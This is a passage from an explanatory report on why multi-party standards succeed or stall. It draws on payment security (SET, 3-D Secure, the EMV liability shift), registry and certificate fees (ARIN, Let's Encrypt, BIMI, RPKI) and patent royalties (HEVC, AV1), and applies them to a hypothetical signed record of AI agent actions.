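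Lower fees could have compensated merchants. Card networks charged more for telephone and internet sales than for shop sales. Roberts reported in April 1998 that Visa and MasterCard had indicated they would treat SET purchases like shop purchases. MasterCard also changed its rules for disputed charges that month. According to InternetNews' *MasterCard Modifies SET Policy for Online Transactions*, a SET certificate would give a merchant extra evidence if a customer denied making a purchase.

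*Electronic Commerce*, apparently written later that year, reported that the networks had relaxed some rules on disputed charges but had not lowered interchange, despite calls to do so. Interchange is the fee a merchant pays on each card sale, through its own bank, to the bank that issued the card. The reports are consistent if the networks never followed through on their offer of lower rates. Either way, merchants could not count on lower rates when estimating their costs.

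### How each waited for the other

Wal-Mart thought there was a business case for SET, but its strategy manager said consumers would need wallets and certificates before merchants would offer the option. Consumers had little reason to install a wallet until merchants accepted it.

David's *Get ready, SET, wait* found that three of Australia's four largest banks were also unwilling to proceed until they saw more demand, while merchants said mass demand would not come without the banks' support. A MasterCard executive told David that three of the four had already built SET systems, but only ANZ's was active. A Visa executive said that switching one on cost less than people believed.

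If they were right, some banks had already paid much of the integration cost and still held back, which suggests a coordination problem. But cost and inconvenience were still obstacles. Westpac disliked the certificate download process, National Australia Bank thought verification took too long, and the wine merchant Cellarmaster called SET costly to set up. A bank that switched on its system would still have faced slow payments and confused customers.

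In *Failures of SET Implementation*, Jarupunphol and Mitchell attributed SET's failure to the burden it placed on buyers and to a lack of support from governments and other outside bodies. They suggested financial inducements and wallets pre-installed in browsers. They relied on published criticisms of SET and did not survey the firms that had rejected it, but their diagnosis fits what merchants told reporters. SET's managers claimed that the number of users had risen by over 300% since 1998, but such growth means little without a starting figure.

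### 3-D Secure moved the work to the banks

Visa's next scheme, 3-D Secure, removed the buyer's software altogether. Jarupunphol and Mitchell, in *Measuring 3-D Secure and 3D SET Against E-Commerce End-User Requirements*, set out the steps:

1. The buyer enters the card details on the merchant's site, over SSL.
2. A plug-in on the merchant's server asks Visa's central directory where to find the issuer's authentication server.
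3. The directory confirms with that server that the card is enrolled, and sends its address to the plug-in.
4. The plug-in redirects the buyer to the issuer's server, which asks for a password or other proof of identity.
5. The issuer's server signs the result and sends the buyer back to the merchant.
6. The merchant asks its bank to approve the payment in the usual way.

The merchant still had to install something, but the issuer took over most of the work of identifying the buyer. Visa ran the directory. The tradeoff was that the merchant could again see the card number, which SET had hidden.

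A rival design, 3D SET, kept more of the original standard by moving the buyer's wallet and certificate to the issuer's server. Both designs changed who bore the cost without any payment between the parties. Merchants still risked losing sales, since 3-D Secure added a step between the customer and the purchase. One Australian merchant had already complained that "the drop-off rate is enormous" whenever customers had to fill in a long form. Jarupunphol and Mitchell compared the designs against a list of requirements and did not measure how many sales merchants lost or how many firms adopted either scheme.

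### Chip cards and the liability shift

The United States was late to replace the magnetic stripe on payment cards with a chip. Criminals can copy a stripe onto a counterfeit card, but a chip produces a new code for each transaction. The chip standard is called EMV, after Europay, MasterCard and Visa.

US card networks announced in 2011 and 2012 that they would change who paid for fraud, whereas in many other countries governments led or required the switch to chip cards. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) explain the rule in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*. Card issuers had generally borne the losses from fraud in shops. From 1 October 2015, the merchant bore the loss from a counterfeit card if the issuer had supplied a chip card and the merchant had no terminal that could read the chip. If both had adopted the chip, or neither had, the issuer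 generally still paid. Fuel pumps had until at least October 2020.

This rule avoided the deadlock that had held up SET. Buyers had nothing to install. Once an issuer sent out chip cards, each merchant had a reason to upgrade, regardless of what other merchants did. Visa (2019) counted 159 million active Visa chip cards in the United States in September 2015 and 521 million by June 2019.

Merchants were slower to begin. The Congressional Research Service (2015) cited an industry estimate, made three months before the deadline, that only 25% of retailers would be ready. Merchants had to install a terminal and have their payment processor certify it. Hayashi and colleagues report that certification delays mainly affected small and medium-sized merchants, some of which remained liable even though they had bought the equipment. Visa responded in 2016 by temporarily barring issuers from charging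 merchants for counterfeit losses below $25. It later limited how many fraudulent payments per account a merchant could be charged for.

Small merchants also had less to gain from upgrading. In the first year after the shift, restaurants lost an average of 2.99 basis points (2.99 cents per $100 of sales) to fraud on magnetic-stripe payments. At that rate, a restaurant with $500,000 in magnetic-stripe sales would lose about $150 a year. Department stores lost 25.43 basis points, or about $1.27 million on $500 million of such sales. Banking Exchange's *EMV shift is on* reported that some smaller businesses had decided an upgrade was not worth the cost.

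The pattern of adoption fits these incentives. By value, chip payments made up 46% of in-person card sales at grocery stores and 32% at department stores, but only 13% at restaurants. The figures come from payment processors that handled about 30% of the relevant transactions. They don't prove that higher losses caused faster adoption, because criminals may also have targeted the remaining old terminals in trades where most shops had upgraded.

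### What changed in terminals and fraud

The Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, later measured chip use and the fraud rate on debit cards. Its results look much less favourable than Visa's.

| Measure | Before or at the shift | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US locations accepting chip cards | 392,000 (September 2015) | 3.7 million (June 2019) | Visa |
| Chip share of in-person credit and ordinary debit payments | Under 5% (2015) | Nearly 90% (2022) | Kansas City Fed |
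| Counterfeit fraud in dollars, all US merchants | September 2015 | 62% lower (March 2019) | Visa |
| Counterfeit fraud on debit networks that traditionally used signatures | 9.0 basis points (2015) | 9.1 basis points (2021) | Kansas City Fed |
| Counterfeit fraud on debit networks that traditionally used PINs | 3.2 basis points (2015) | 1.7 basis points (2021) | Kansas City Fed |

Visa also reported an 87% fall at merchants that had upgraded. The 62% fall at all merchants is more informative, because the 87% figure overstates the benefit to the country if criminals moved to merchants that had not upgraded. Visa and the Kansas City Fed may both be right, since Visa counted dollars lost on its own credit and debit cards up to 2019, while the Fed calculated rates for debit cards up to 2021. The rate the Fed calculated for networks that traditionally used signatures had fallen to 6.6 basis points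 in 2017 before rising again.

One possible reason for the rise is that criminals copied the magnetic stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, so that the terminal would read the stripe instead. The debit figures depend on assumptions about how much fraud took place in person, but they still make it hard to claim that chips permanently cut counterfeit fraud across all US cards. The evidence that terminals and chip use grew is much stronger.

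### Incentive or transfer

Before 2015, card issuers paid for most fraud in shops, so a merchant that bought a better terminal bore the cost while the issuer received much of the benefit. Hayashi and colleagues argue that liability should fall on the parties able to address fraud, because they may otherwise do too little about it. The 2015 rule gave merchants a strong reason to accept chip payments, because their fraud losses on these were about 0.02 basis points, compared with 9.24 on magnetic-stripe payments.

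Merchants saw the liability shift as making them pay for somebody else's losses. Their fraud losses on in-person signature payments rose from 1.02 basis points of sales before the shift to 6.88 in the year after it. Overall fraud on magnetic-stripe payments had not risen over that period, so Hayashi and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the new rule. They expected merchants' share of the losses to fall as more merchants adopted chips. In 2021, though, merchants on the traditional signature networks for debit cards lost 7.9 basis points to in-person fraud, while issuers lost 4.3. On the PIN networks, merchants' losses had fallen since 2017, and issuers still bore more of the losses than merchants did.

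*Bastille Day for the Banks*, by the convenience-store trade association NACS, put the cost of the change to chip cards at close to $30 billion. The change was meant to reduce counterfeit fraud of about $3.5 billion a year. The savings would have taken more than eight years to cover the cost if chips had eliminated all of that fraud, and about fourteen years if they had reduced it by 62%. The estimate comes from an opponent of the change, but it shows why merchants wanted a say in the design. NACS preferred to require PINs on every payment. Most merchants could already accept PINs, which also protect against fraud with lost or stolen cards. US credit cards did not require PINs, and the rate of fraud with lost or stolen cards on the signature debit networks almost tripled between 2015 and 2021.

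Merchants also alleged that the networks had moved the liability without reducing interchange or processing fees (JD Journal, 2025). Interchange, typically 1% to 2% of a sale, already helped to cover fraud losses (Fortune, 2015).

A group of merchants sued the four big card networks in 2016, claiming that they had conspired to adopt nearly identical liability rules on the same day and so prevented merchants from steering customers towards a network with better terms (American Banker, *Visa, Mastercard settle merchant suit for nearly $200M*). Two Florida shops said they had to pay 212 of their 220 disputed charges over nine months only because of the liability shift (Digital Transactions, *Another Merchant Lawsuit Settlement Is Reached, This One on EMV-Related Chargebacks*). The networks denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $231.7 million in total. The court had not decided whether they broke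 the law, and the liability rule remains in force.

The invented accounts show how both sides can be right. The tool vendors lose 10 by adopting the signed record. If a liability rule made refusing cost them 12, they would adopt it and be 10 worse off than before. If the developer instead paid them 12 to adopt it, they would be 2 better off than before. In both cases adopting leaves them 2 better off than refusing, so the incentive is the same and only the division of the cost differs. The card networks' rule likewise corrected merchants' incentive to upgrade but did not compensate them for the expense.

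A penalty can also make firms adopt a standard that isn't worth having. If the developer gained only 35, the record would cost 5 more than it was worth, and no side payments could leave everyone better off, but a large enough penalty would still secure adoption. This danger is smaller when the penalty equals the harm that a firm's refusal causes, as counterfeit losses roughly do. But some of the fraud that one shop avoids may move to another. Fraud losses at petrol stations, which were still exempt from the liability shift, rose from 1.31 to 5.29 basis points after other merchants' liability changed.

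A lower interchange rate only for chip payments would have compensated merchants for upgrading by having issuers share their savings. The cut need not have been large. In a separate dispute over interchange that dates from 2005, Visa and Mastercard agreed to reduce US credit-card fees by 0.1 percentage points for five years, and a judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in June 2026. Telegraph India's *US judge clears preliminary approval for Visa, Mastercard's $38 billion settlement* reports fees of $118.8 billion in 2025, at an average of 2.36%. Those figures imply sales of about $5 trillion, so the cut would save merchants roughly $5 billion a year. Retailers including Walmart objected that they would still pay too much, particularly to accept rewards cards.

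## Setting fees for shared services

Besides the work inside each firm, most multi-party standards need services that every adopter relies on and no single adopter runs. The signed record of agent actions would need four:

- a registry that lists the developers who sign records, with their keys
- a certificate authority that checks who each developer is and vouches for its key
- a test laboratory that checks products, for example whether a hotel's booking system really rejects an altered record
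- a secretariat that maintains the specification, runs meetings and handles complaints

A laboratory does new work for every product, so charging for each test makes sense. But a registry costs almost as much to run for ten firms as for a thousand. One more look-up costs almost nothing, so there is no obvious price for it.

| Way to pay | Who bears most of the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
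| Flat dues | Small firms, relative to their size | Small firms stay out |
| Dues by revenue | Large firms | The largest payers expect control |
| Charges per use | Heavy users | The price is highest while users are few |
| Sponsorship | Firms that gain when others adopt | Sponsors can leave |
| Public money | Taxpayers | Funding depends on the government of the day |

Charging per use can delay the adoption of a new standard. Suppose, for illustration, that the registry costs $10 million a year. If hotels and other tool vendors looked up a billion keys a year, a charge of 1 cent per look-up would cover the cost. In an early year with only 10 million look-ups, the charge would have to be $1. Tool vendors would pay it, and they already lose by adopting the record. The registry would do better to make look-ups free for everyone and charge developers to list a key.

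### A registry with 100 members

Suppose the same registry has 100 members, five with revenue of $10 billion each and 95 with revenue of $10 million each. These numbers are invented.

| | Each large firm | Each small firm | Share paid by the five large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat dues | $100,000 (0.001% of revenue) | $100,000 (1% of revenue) | 5% |
| Dues by revenue | $1.96 million (0.02%) | $1,963 (0.02%) | 98% |

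Flat dues would probably drive away most of the small firms. Dues based on revenue would keep them, but the five large firms would then pay nearly all the dues and would expect to decide how the registry spends the money.

If every member has one vote, the small firms can approve a new service and leave the large ones to pay for it. If votes are weighted by dues, any three of the large firms have 59% of the votes and can outvote everybody else. They could, for instance, make it slow and difficult to remove a large developer's key after misuse. One compromise is to weight votes by dues on the budget and give each member one vote on the rules. But the two can overlap, because a rule that requires faster removal of keys also requires more staff.

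Basing dues on revenue also makes the registry dependent on a few members. If one large firm left, everyone else's dues would rise by 24%, compared with 1% under flat dues.

The small firms' fees matter very little, however. If all 95 small firms left, each large firm would pay $2 million instead of $1.96 million. Admitting them for free would cost each large firm about $37,000, which would be worth it if the record works better with the small firms in it. The registry's charter would then have to give the small firms a vote that did not depend on payment.

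Revenue is also hard to verify, and some registries base fees on something else. The American Registry for Internet Numbers (ARIN) is the nonprofit registry for the United States, Canada and part of the Caribbean. Its *Fee Schedule* for 2026 sets annual fees by the amount of address space a customer holds, which ARIN can check in its own records. The fee is $275 for up to 256 IPv4 addresses and $282,240 for more than 67 million. It doubles each time the size limit quadruples, so larger holders pay more in total but less per address, from about $1.07 each for a customer with 256 addresses to less than half a cent for the largest holders.

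### Free certificates for websites

A website needs a certificate from an authority that browsers trust before it can offer HTTPS encryption without triggering a warning. Certificates used to be a yearly expense. Aas, Barnes and colleagues report in *Let's Encrypt* that in mid-2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year to cover one domain name. Their prices ranged from $69 to $399, although browsers treated all these basic certificates identically.

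Setting up a certificate also took work, often more than an hour. Administrators had to generate a key, prove control of the domain, pay, and install the certificate. They had to repeat the process every year or so, and about a fifth of certificates lapsed before their owners renewed them.

Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, removed both the payment and the labour:

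1. Software on the web server asks for a certificate for a domain name.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a random value.
3. The software places that value at an agreed address on the site.
4. Let's Encrypt fetches it, which confirms that the applicant controls the domain.
5. Let's Encrypt issues the certificate, and the software can install it.

The certificates last 90 days, which encourages administrators to automate renewal because few people would want to do it by hand every quarter.

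The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, spent about $3.0 million in 2018, two-thirds of it on staff. Corporate sponsors provided 83% of its funding, grants and major gifts 14%, and individuals 3%. Early commitments came from Akamai, Cisco, Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Major contributors hold some board seats, alongside people from universities and public-interest bodies.

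In January 2019 its valid certificates covered 155 million names, so the service cost about 2 cents per name, excluding donated hosting. Charging each owner that amount would probably have cost more than it raised.

ISRG also had to get browsers to trust its certificates. It considered buying an established authority's master key for an estimated $1 million to $8 million. Instead, it signed an agreement with IdenTrust, an existing authority, to vouch for the new certificates, so nearly every browser accepted them from the start. ISRG (2019) reported that the encrypted share of page loads worldwide rose from 39% to over 80% in the four years after it issued its first certificates.

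### Price, automation and browser warnings

A company called StartCom had already offered free certificates to non-commercial sites since 2011, though it charged for cancelling one. In 2015, between 55% and 70% of page loads were still unencrypted. Another scheme, DANE, published in 2012, let site owners vouch for their own keys through the domain-name system without buying a certificate. Almost no websites adopted it, because it required changes to both browsers and servers, and neither side had a reason to go first.

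Automating certificates made more difference than making them free could have made alone, but the automation depended on their being free. By 2019 around 200 hosting companies had built Let's Encrypt into their services, and some turned on encryption automatically for every customer. Aas and colleagues argue that most could not have done this if they had to pay for each certificate. With paid certificates, an expired credit card could have stopped automatic renewal even for a single site.

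Meanwhile, browsers were discouraging sites from staying unencrypted. In January 2017 Google's Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Google's search engine had also given encrypted sites a slight advantage in its rankings since 2014.

Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the web's million most popular from 2015 to 2019, and their counts allow a rough separation of these causes:

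| Date | Sites without encryption | Sites using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 62,142 | 0 |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 330 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 8,199 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 18,326 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 30,229 |

The number of unencrypted sites fell by 41,780. Even if every site using Let's Encrypt in 2019 had previously been unencrypted, more than a quarter of the fall would have come from sites that used other certificate authorities. The real share must be higher, because many popular sites switched to Let's Encrypt from a certificate they already had. Some of the sites using other authorities didn't pay for certificates either, since Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites, had included them free in its service since 2014.

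The timing also suggests that the warnings led sites to adopt encryption. In the 13 months to February 2017, when free automated certificates were already available, about 600 of these sites a month adopted it. In the following 11 months, just after Chrome's first warning, about 1,700 a month did. Hosting companies were adding Let's Encrypt during the same period, so the warning can't explain the whole increase.

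Price matters even less to the growth in encrypted traffic, because a few very large sites receive much of that traffic. Let's Encrypt certificates secured only 3.7% of new encrypted connections made by users of Firefox's test version in September 2019. The busiest sites mostly used commercial certificate authorities, and a $178 bill would hardly have deterred them. Free, automatic certificates probably account for much of the growth among small sites, while warnings, search rankings and concern about surveillance better explain the growth among large ones.

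The commercial sellers did not respond by cutting their list prices. The same five averaged $185 in 2019.

### Logos in e-mail

A yearly charge is harder to remove when a person has to do the checking. Brand Indicators for Message Identification (BIMI) lets a company show its logo beside its emails in recipients' inboxes. The company must first adopt DMARC, a free standard that lets a domain's owner tell mail services to quarantine or reject messages that fail authentication.

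The BIMI specification makes certificates optional, and Yahoo has displayed logos without one. Gmail requires a certificate, which a company buys from a commercial authority and renews about once a year. For the stricter kind of certificate, the authority checks the applicant's identity and whether the applicant has registered the logo as a trade mark. These checks take staff time, whereas software can test control of a domain in seconds.

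The charge for a BIMI certificate does less harm than a charge for website encryption did. A company that adopts DMARC without buying the certificate still protects recipients against forged mail and misses out only on the logo. But the logo is also BIMI's incentive for adopting DMARC, and that incentive is weaker for a small business that would have to pay for a certificate and perhaps a trade mark as well.

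The promoters of the signed record would face the same choice. Sponsors could fund an automatic service if a certificate only had to show that a developer controlled a domain. If it had to identify the company responsible for an agent, somebody would have to pay for the checks every year.

### ARIN's terms for routing security

North American networks were slow to adopt RPKI, the certificate system for internet routes, and many operators blamed ARIN's contracts. *Lowering Legal Barriers to RPKI Adoption* (Yoo and Wishnick, 2018) is based on a year of industry interviews and analysis of the agreements. ARIN did not charge separately for RPKI. Over ten years, it had spent about $6 million on the service from its general budget, which was $22 million a year and funded by its members.

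ARIN's routing data was free, but networks had to accept its Relying Party Agreement to download it. The agreement required a network that used the data to check routes to cover ARIN's legal costs and losses if a third party sued over that use, even if ARIN had been negligent. Many companies' purchasing rules barred engineers from accepting such a clause without legal review, and some engineers did not think RPKI was worth the trouble.

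The other four regional registries let software developers include the file needed to reach their data. ARIN made users fetch its file separately, and Yoo and Wishnick cite an estimate that 20% of the networks checking routes left out ARIN's data. Address holders in North America therefore got less protection from signing. In *Report on Legal Barriers to RPKI Adoption*, a discussion on an operators' mailing list, Snijders objected that Dutch or Indian networks should not need a contract with ARIN to protect ARIN's members.

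ARIN had reason to be cautious, because a fault in RPKI could cut off many networks at once and a large court award could threaten ARIN, which keeps North America's address records. Yoo and Wishnick accepted that some agreement might be reasonable, but they doubted that ARIN needed the indemnity. Its disclaimers already offered substantial protection, and they found no negligence suits over comparable services. The indemnity also moved the cost of ARIN's mistakes onto networks that could not prevent them.

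One proposal is to have a separate organisation run the service, so that a lawsuit would not endanger the address registry. Yoo (2019) noted that members already fund similar bodies, but that a new one might reach the same conclusions as ARIN.

### Why holders of old addresses refused

Organisations that received addresses before ARIN's creation in 1997 could keep them in the registry without signing a contract or paying a fee. To sign routes under RPKI, they had to accept ARIN's standard agreement, which until 2022 included a statement that they had no property rights in their addresses. Many believed they owned their addresses and would not give up that claim for a security feature. Yoo and Wishnick concluded that requiring the agreement for RPKI was probably not getting these holders to sign it and was turning them away from RPKI. Europe's registry offered several ways to use RPKI without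 signing the full membership contract.

They were careful not to overstate the effect. Most network operators that had accepted the agreement for old addresses had still not deployed RPKI, so something else was holding those operators back. They also found the indemnity's effect hard to assess. ARIN's members had all accepted a comparable clause in their main contract, and company lawyers more often described the indemnity as a reason against adoption than as an automatic bar.

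ARIN changed its terms several times:

| Date | Change | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Users no longer had to click to accept the agreement on checking | The indemnity |
| October 2018 | Software could collect the user's acceptance during installation | An extra step that interrupted automatic installation |
| October 2019 | The indemnity no longer covered ARIN's gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Cover for ordinary negligence |
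| September 2022 | ARIN recognised contractual rights in addresses, and let software include its file | Unclear wording on using the data for routing |
| August 2025 | Holders of old addresses could return to having no contract after an adverse change by ARIN | RPKI still required an agreement and fees |

After the 2018 change, Maddison (2019), in the same mailing-list discussion, welcomed reports that developers of checking software were not interested in building ARIN's acceptance step into their products. The 2022 change worked better. Yoo (2023), in *Progress Report on Legal Barriers to RPKI Adoption*, found that several programs now included ARIN's file. He considered the property-rights complaint fully resolved and the indemnity complaint partly resolved.

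ARIN reported that more than 93% of the address resources in its registry were under agreement by late 2025. Address holders also had more reason to sign once large carriers began checking routes, so it's uncertain how much of RPKI's growth in North America came from the new terms.

### The fee that grew as the terms improved

ARIN had long capped the annual fee for holders of old addresses who accepted its agreement. The cap was $175 in 2023, and ARIN closed it to new entrants at the end of that year. ARIN's *Time is Running Out! The Annual Fee Cap for New LRSA Entrants* (2023) reported a marked rise in applications as the deadline approached. The price evidently mattered to some holders, though those who accept the agreement do not necessarily sign their routes.

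Universities had a lot at stake because many joined the internet early. In *Lock in Your Low ARIN Legacy Fees*, Wallace found that 1,023 of 2,203 blocks assigned to US research and education organisations had no ARIN agreement, and warned that fees could be 20 to 40 times higher for organisations that missed the deadline.

Under the 2026 schedule, a university that holds only 65,536 old addresses pays ARIN no fee if it has no agreement with ARIN. It pays $250 if it accepted an agreement before 2024, and $4,410 if it accepts one now. ARIN (2026) has approved a further 5% rise in its standard fees for 2027.

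That charge may now exceed the technical cost of signing. IS3C's *To Deploy or Not to Deploy, That’s the Question*, by a group of experts linked to the UN's Internet Governance Forum, states that RPKI generally does not need a large investment. It also lists obstacles that a discount would not remove, including complexity, low awareness and managers with different priorities.

A cheaper option would separate the two services. Band (2022), in *Normal ARIN registration service fees for LRSA entrants after 31 Dec 2023*, asked ARIN to give holders without an agreement just a certificate, so they could run the rest of the system themselves, as Brazil's registry allowed. This would answer the complaints about both fees and contracts, but paying members might reasonably object, since their dues built the service.

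### When the fee is the real obstacle

A fee is likely to be the main obstacle if it is large compared with both the firm's gain and its integration cost. In the invented example, connecting a hotel to the signed record cost $40,000. Registry dues of $1,963 would raise the first-year cost by about 5%, while flat dues of $100,000 would more than triple it. A small fee can also matter if having to pay it prevents automation, as it did for website certificates.

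A fee can be too small to explain why a firm refuses to adopt a standard. ARIN lets some of its smallest customers hold extra IPv6 addresses without moving up a price band, but this concession ends on 31 December (ARIN, 2026). At 2026 rates, the affected customers would then pay an extra $275 a year. A business that gave up IPv6 to avoid that increase probably had little use for IPv6.

To find out whether a firm objects to the fee or the contract, a promoter can ask whether it would join under the same contract for no fee, and whether it would pay the full fee under a better contract. ARIN's agreement on checking routes in effect tested a zero fee, and engineers still turned it down. Promoters can also learn from firms that already pay the fee but do not use the standard, because a lower price is unlikely to change their behaviour.

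The answers may be hard to separate, since a firm that accepts a small fee today may fear a large one later. ARIN limits annual increases in its standard fees to 5%, but an organisation that pays nothing now could still worry about depending on a supplier it cannot replace. A right to leave, like the one ARIN added in 2025, addresses that worry more directly than a discount does. Halving the dues for the signed record's registry would not reassure a developer worried about who can revoke its keys.

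## Settling patent royalties before firms commit

A standards body sets its own dues but cannot set the royalties on patents owned by others. A standard-essential patent covers something that every product must do to follow the standard, so firms that comply cannot design around it. Suppose the signed record of agent actions required a particular way of linking each entry to the one before, and a university held a patent on that technique. Every AI developer that signed records would then need the university's permission.

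Standards bodies commonly ask participants to disclose such patents and to promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms (FRAND, or RAND in much American writing). The promise guarantees that a licence will be available but does not set the price, which the owner and user negotiate later and may end up disputing in court.

Two common arrangements make the price of using patents clearer. In a patent pool, several owners offer all their relevant patents under one licence and share the income. Under a royalty-free policy, participants promise to charge nothing for patents that the standard needs. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for web pages, has such a policy. Neither arrangement binds a patent owner who has not agreed to it.

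### Why separate owners price adoption out

Suppose 100 firms are considering a standard, and the most each would pay for it ranges evenly from almost nothing to $100. Royalties are the only cost of adopting it. If the total royalty per firm is a fraction *P* of $100, then a fraction 1 − *P* of the firms adopt.

Each patent owner chooses its own royalty, *r*, and takes the others' as given. Its income is *r* × (1 − *P*). A small increase in *r* brings in more from the firms that still adopt, in proportion to 1 − *P*, but loses *r* from each firm that drops out. The two effects balance when *r* = 1 − *P*. If *N* owners all reason this way, the total royalty is *P* = *N* × (1 − *P*), which gives:

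*P* = *N*/(*N* + 1), and adoption = 1/(*N* + 1)

| Separate owners | Royalty to each | Total royalty | Firms that adopt | Owners' combined income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 | 50% | $2,500 |
| 3 | $25 | $75 | 25% | $1,875 |
| 9 | $10 | $90 | 10% | $900 |

Nine patent owners who each ask for only $10 together price out 90% of the firms. They also earn less in total than a single owner would, because each ignores the income the other eight lose because of its royalty. Lemley and Shapiro (2007), in *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking*, reach the same result for three owners, whose separate royalties cut output to half of what it would be under a single owner. Royalty stacking is their term for separate claims adding up on one product.

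If the three owners formed a pool, it would charge $50 and adoption would double to 50%. Each owner's income would rise from $625 to $833. The pool would prevent the losses caused by setting royalties separately, but its royalty would still price out half the firms.

Pools are hard to hold together, though. If one of nine owners stayed out while the other eight pooled their patents, the outsider and the pool would each charge $33.33. The outsider would earn $1,111, four times what it would earn in a complete pool. The other eight would earn $139 each, more than the $100 each would earn without a pool, so they would have no reason to disband. If there were only three owners and one stayed out, the other two would earn more by disbanding, so an owner who expected them to disband would join. Lemley and Shapiro likewise expect an owner to stay out unless it thinks its absence would make the pool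 collapse. They cite a study of nine pools, some of which were missing up to two-thirds of the eligible owners.

The model omits several things that matter in practice, including integration costs and network benefits. If each firm also had to spend $40 on its own systems, adoption would fall to 60% with no royalties, 30% with one patent owner and 15% with three. Network benefits could reduce adoption further, because every firm priced out would make the standard less valuable to the others.

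Other omissions have the opposite effect and tend to exaggerate the problem. Many patent owners sell products that use the standard, so they want it to spread, and they often exchange licences with one another instead of paying. An existing alternative limits what any owner can charge. A fixed fee also discourages wider use less than one that rises with use. The figures therefore show the direction of the problem more reliably than its size.

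### HEVC and the founding of a rival

One unusually well-documented fee dispute concerns a video compression standard rather than a safety standard. High Efficiency Video Coding (HEVC, also called H.265) reduces the data needed to send or store video. International standards bodies published it in 2013. MPEG LA, a company that runs patent pools, offered a licence in 2014. Another group of patent owners launched a second pool, HEVC Advance, in 2015, and a third, Velos Media, followed in 2017. Some patent owners joined none of the three.

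Each of these pools licensed different patents, and a device maker might need all of them, so the pools did not compete as substitutes. In the model, three such pools would set the same total royalty as three separate patent owners.

In 2015, HEVC Advance also proposed charging video companies 0.5% of the revenue they earned from HEVC video, with no upper limit. It soon added a cap, and in 2018 it dropped the charge on streaming. A share of revenue was a poor measure of what HEVC contributed, because a streaming service earns money mainly from its films and programmes. The proposal also covered large companies that could afford to develop an alternative.

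Amazon, Cisco, Google, Intel, Microsoft, Mozilla and Netflix founded the Alliance for Open Media in September 2015 to create a royalty-free format, which they released as AV1 in 2018. The uncertainty over HEVC gave other companies a reason to combine their efforts. But the proposed content fees cannot fully explain the alliance, because Google and Mozilla had already been developing royalty-free formats.

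The fees may still be discouraging device makers. HP said it had disabled HEVC on some computers in 2024, according to Engadget's *HP and Dell cut HEVC support in some laptops*. TechSpot reported that Dell kept the feature only on certain machines, such as those with built-in 4K screens or separate graphics processors. Buyers of the affected models could add HEVC through other software, including a $0.99 extension from Microsoft, but some said this didn't solve the problem.

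Neither company explained its decision. Tom's Hardware's *Dell and HP disable hardware H.265 decoding on select PCs* attributes the cost-cutting explanation to the technology site Ars Technica. OSNews put the fee at $0.20 a device, rising to $0.24 in 2026, and doubted that 4 cents could justify the change. But a company making 10 million laptops a year would pay $2.4 million at the new rate, and more if it needed licences from other pools. It would owe the fee even on laptops never used to play HEVC video. Dell's decision to keep the feature on machines for demanding video users is consistent with cost-cutting. The 2026 increase is a weaker explanation for HP's decision, which came at least a year before the increase took effect.

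### Royalty claims against AV1

AV1's founders could waive royalties only on patents they controlled. Access Advance (2026), formerly HEVC Advance, says that other companies own patents used in AV1 and that its video distribution pool includes some of them. Sisvel, another licensing company, runs an AV1 pool, and Nokia has also claimed rights.

In March 2026 Dolby, which licenses patents through the Access Advance pool, sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat. According to TechSpot's *Dolby sues Snap over video compression patent claims*, Dolby alleges that AV1 uses inventions that also appear in HEVC and that Dolby never offered royalty-free. Streaming Learning Center's *When There’s No FRAND* describes the suits as the first AV1 claims by one of the pool's licensors against a streaming platform. Dolby wants courts in the United States and Brazil to order Snap to stop using the patents.

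Snap already had a licence for its hardware, and Dolby had offered it a pool licence for video distribution, according to ip fray's *Dolby doubles down on Snap*. In June Dolby added more HEVC patents to its US case and filed a third complaint in Brazil. The claims were still at the pleading stage, so they show that AV1 users face a legal risk but not that they owe royalties.

Companies that chose AV1 to escape royalties may have less protection against Dolby than they would have had with HEVC. *Dolby ratchets up the pressure on Snap* (Ritti, 2026) reports Dolby's position that RAND terms do not apply to its AV1 patents. Dolby took no part in developing AV1 and made no licensing promise about it. Even for HEVC, according to ip fray, the relevant FRAND promise covers decoding video but not encoding it, and a video platform may need to do both.

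The Alliance's policy still has some value if Dolby wins, because adopters would owe nothing for the patents on which its members had waived royalties. But the "royalty-free" promise covers only the participants, so other patent holders could still demand royalties.

### Hold-up and the evidence from prices

Hold-up is a separate problem from stacking, and it can arise with a single patent. Before a firm builds its product, it can refuse an expensive licence and use another technique. Afterwards, the patent owner can threaten to seek a court order stopping sales of the whole product, which lets the owner charge for the firm's cost of changing the product as well as for the invention. Standards make this worse because every other adopter may have built around the same technique.

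Lemley and Shapiro compare the royalties that owners can obtain with a benchmark:

benchmark royalty = *θ* × *B* × *V*

Here *V* is the invention's advantage over the next-best alternative, *θ* is the chance that the patent would survive in court and apply to the product, and *B* is the owner's share of the gain from a settlement. If an invention adds $1 of value to a product, its patent has a 40% chance of success and the parties bargain equally, the benchmark is 20 cents. In their example, ten such patents cover a product that sells for $40 and costs $10 to make. Each owner could obtain at most $3, or 15 times the benchmark, before the maker stopped selling the product, though actual royalties could be lower.

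Lemley and Shapiro also cite the maker of the BlackBerry phone, which paid $612.5 million to settle a patent dispute in which a jury had awarded about $33.5 million. The award did not cover the patents' remaining years, but Lemley and Shapiro think that adding royalties for those years would probably still have left the total much lower than the settlement.

Negotiating royalties before firms design their products removes only part of the overcharge. Lemley and Shapiro calculate that if a patent has a 50% chance of surviving in court, a firm that negotiates this early would still pay at least twice the benchmark, because by agreeing to pay it gives up its chance of proving the patent invalid. Early negotiation removes the whole overcharge only if the patent is certain to survive. A standards body should therefore check whether the patents that participants declare are valid and essential,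 as well as asking for prices.

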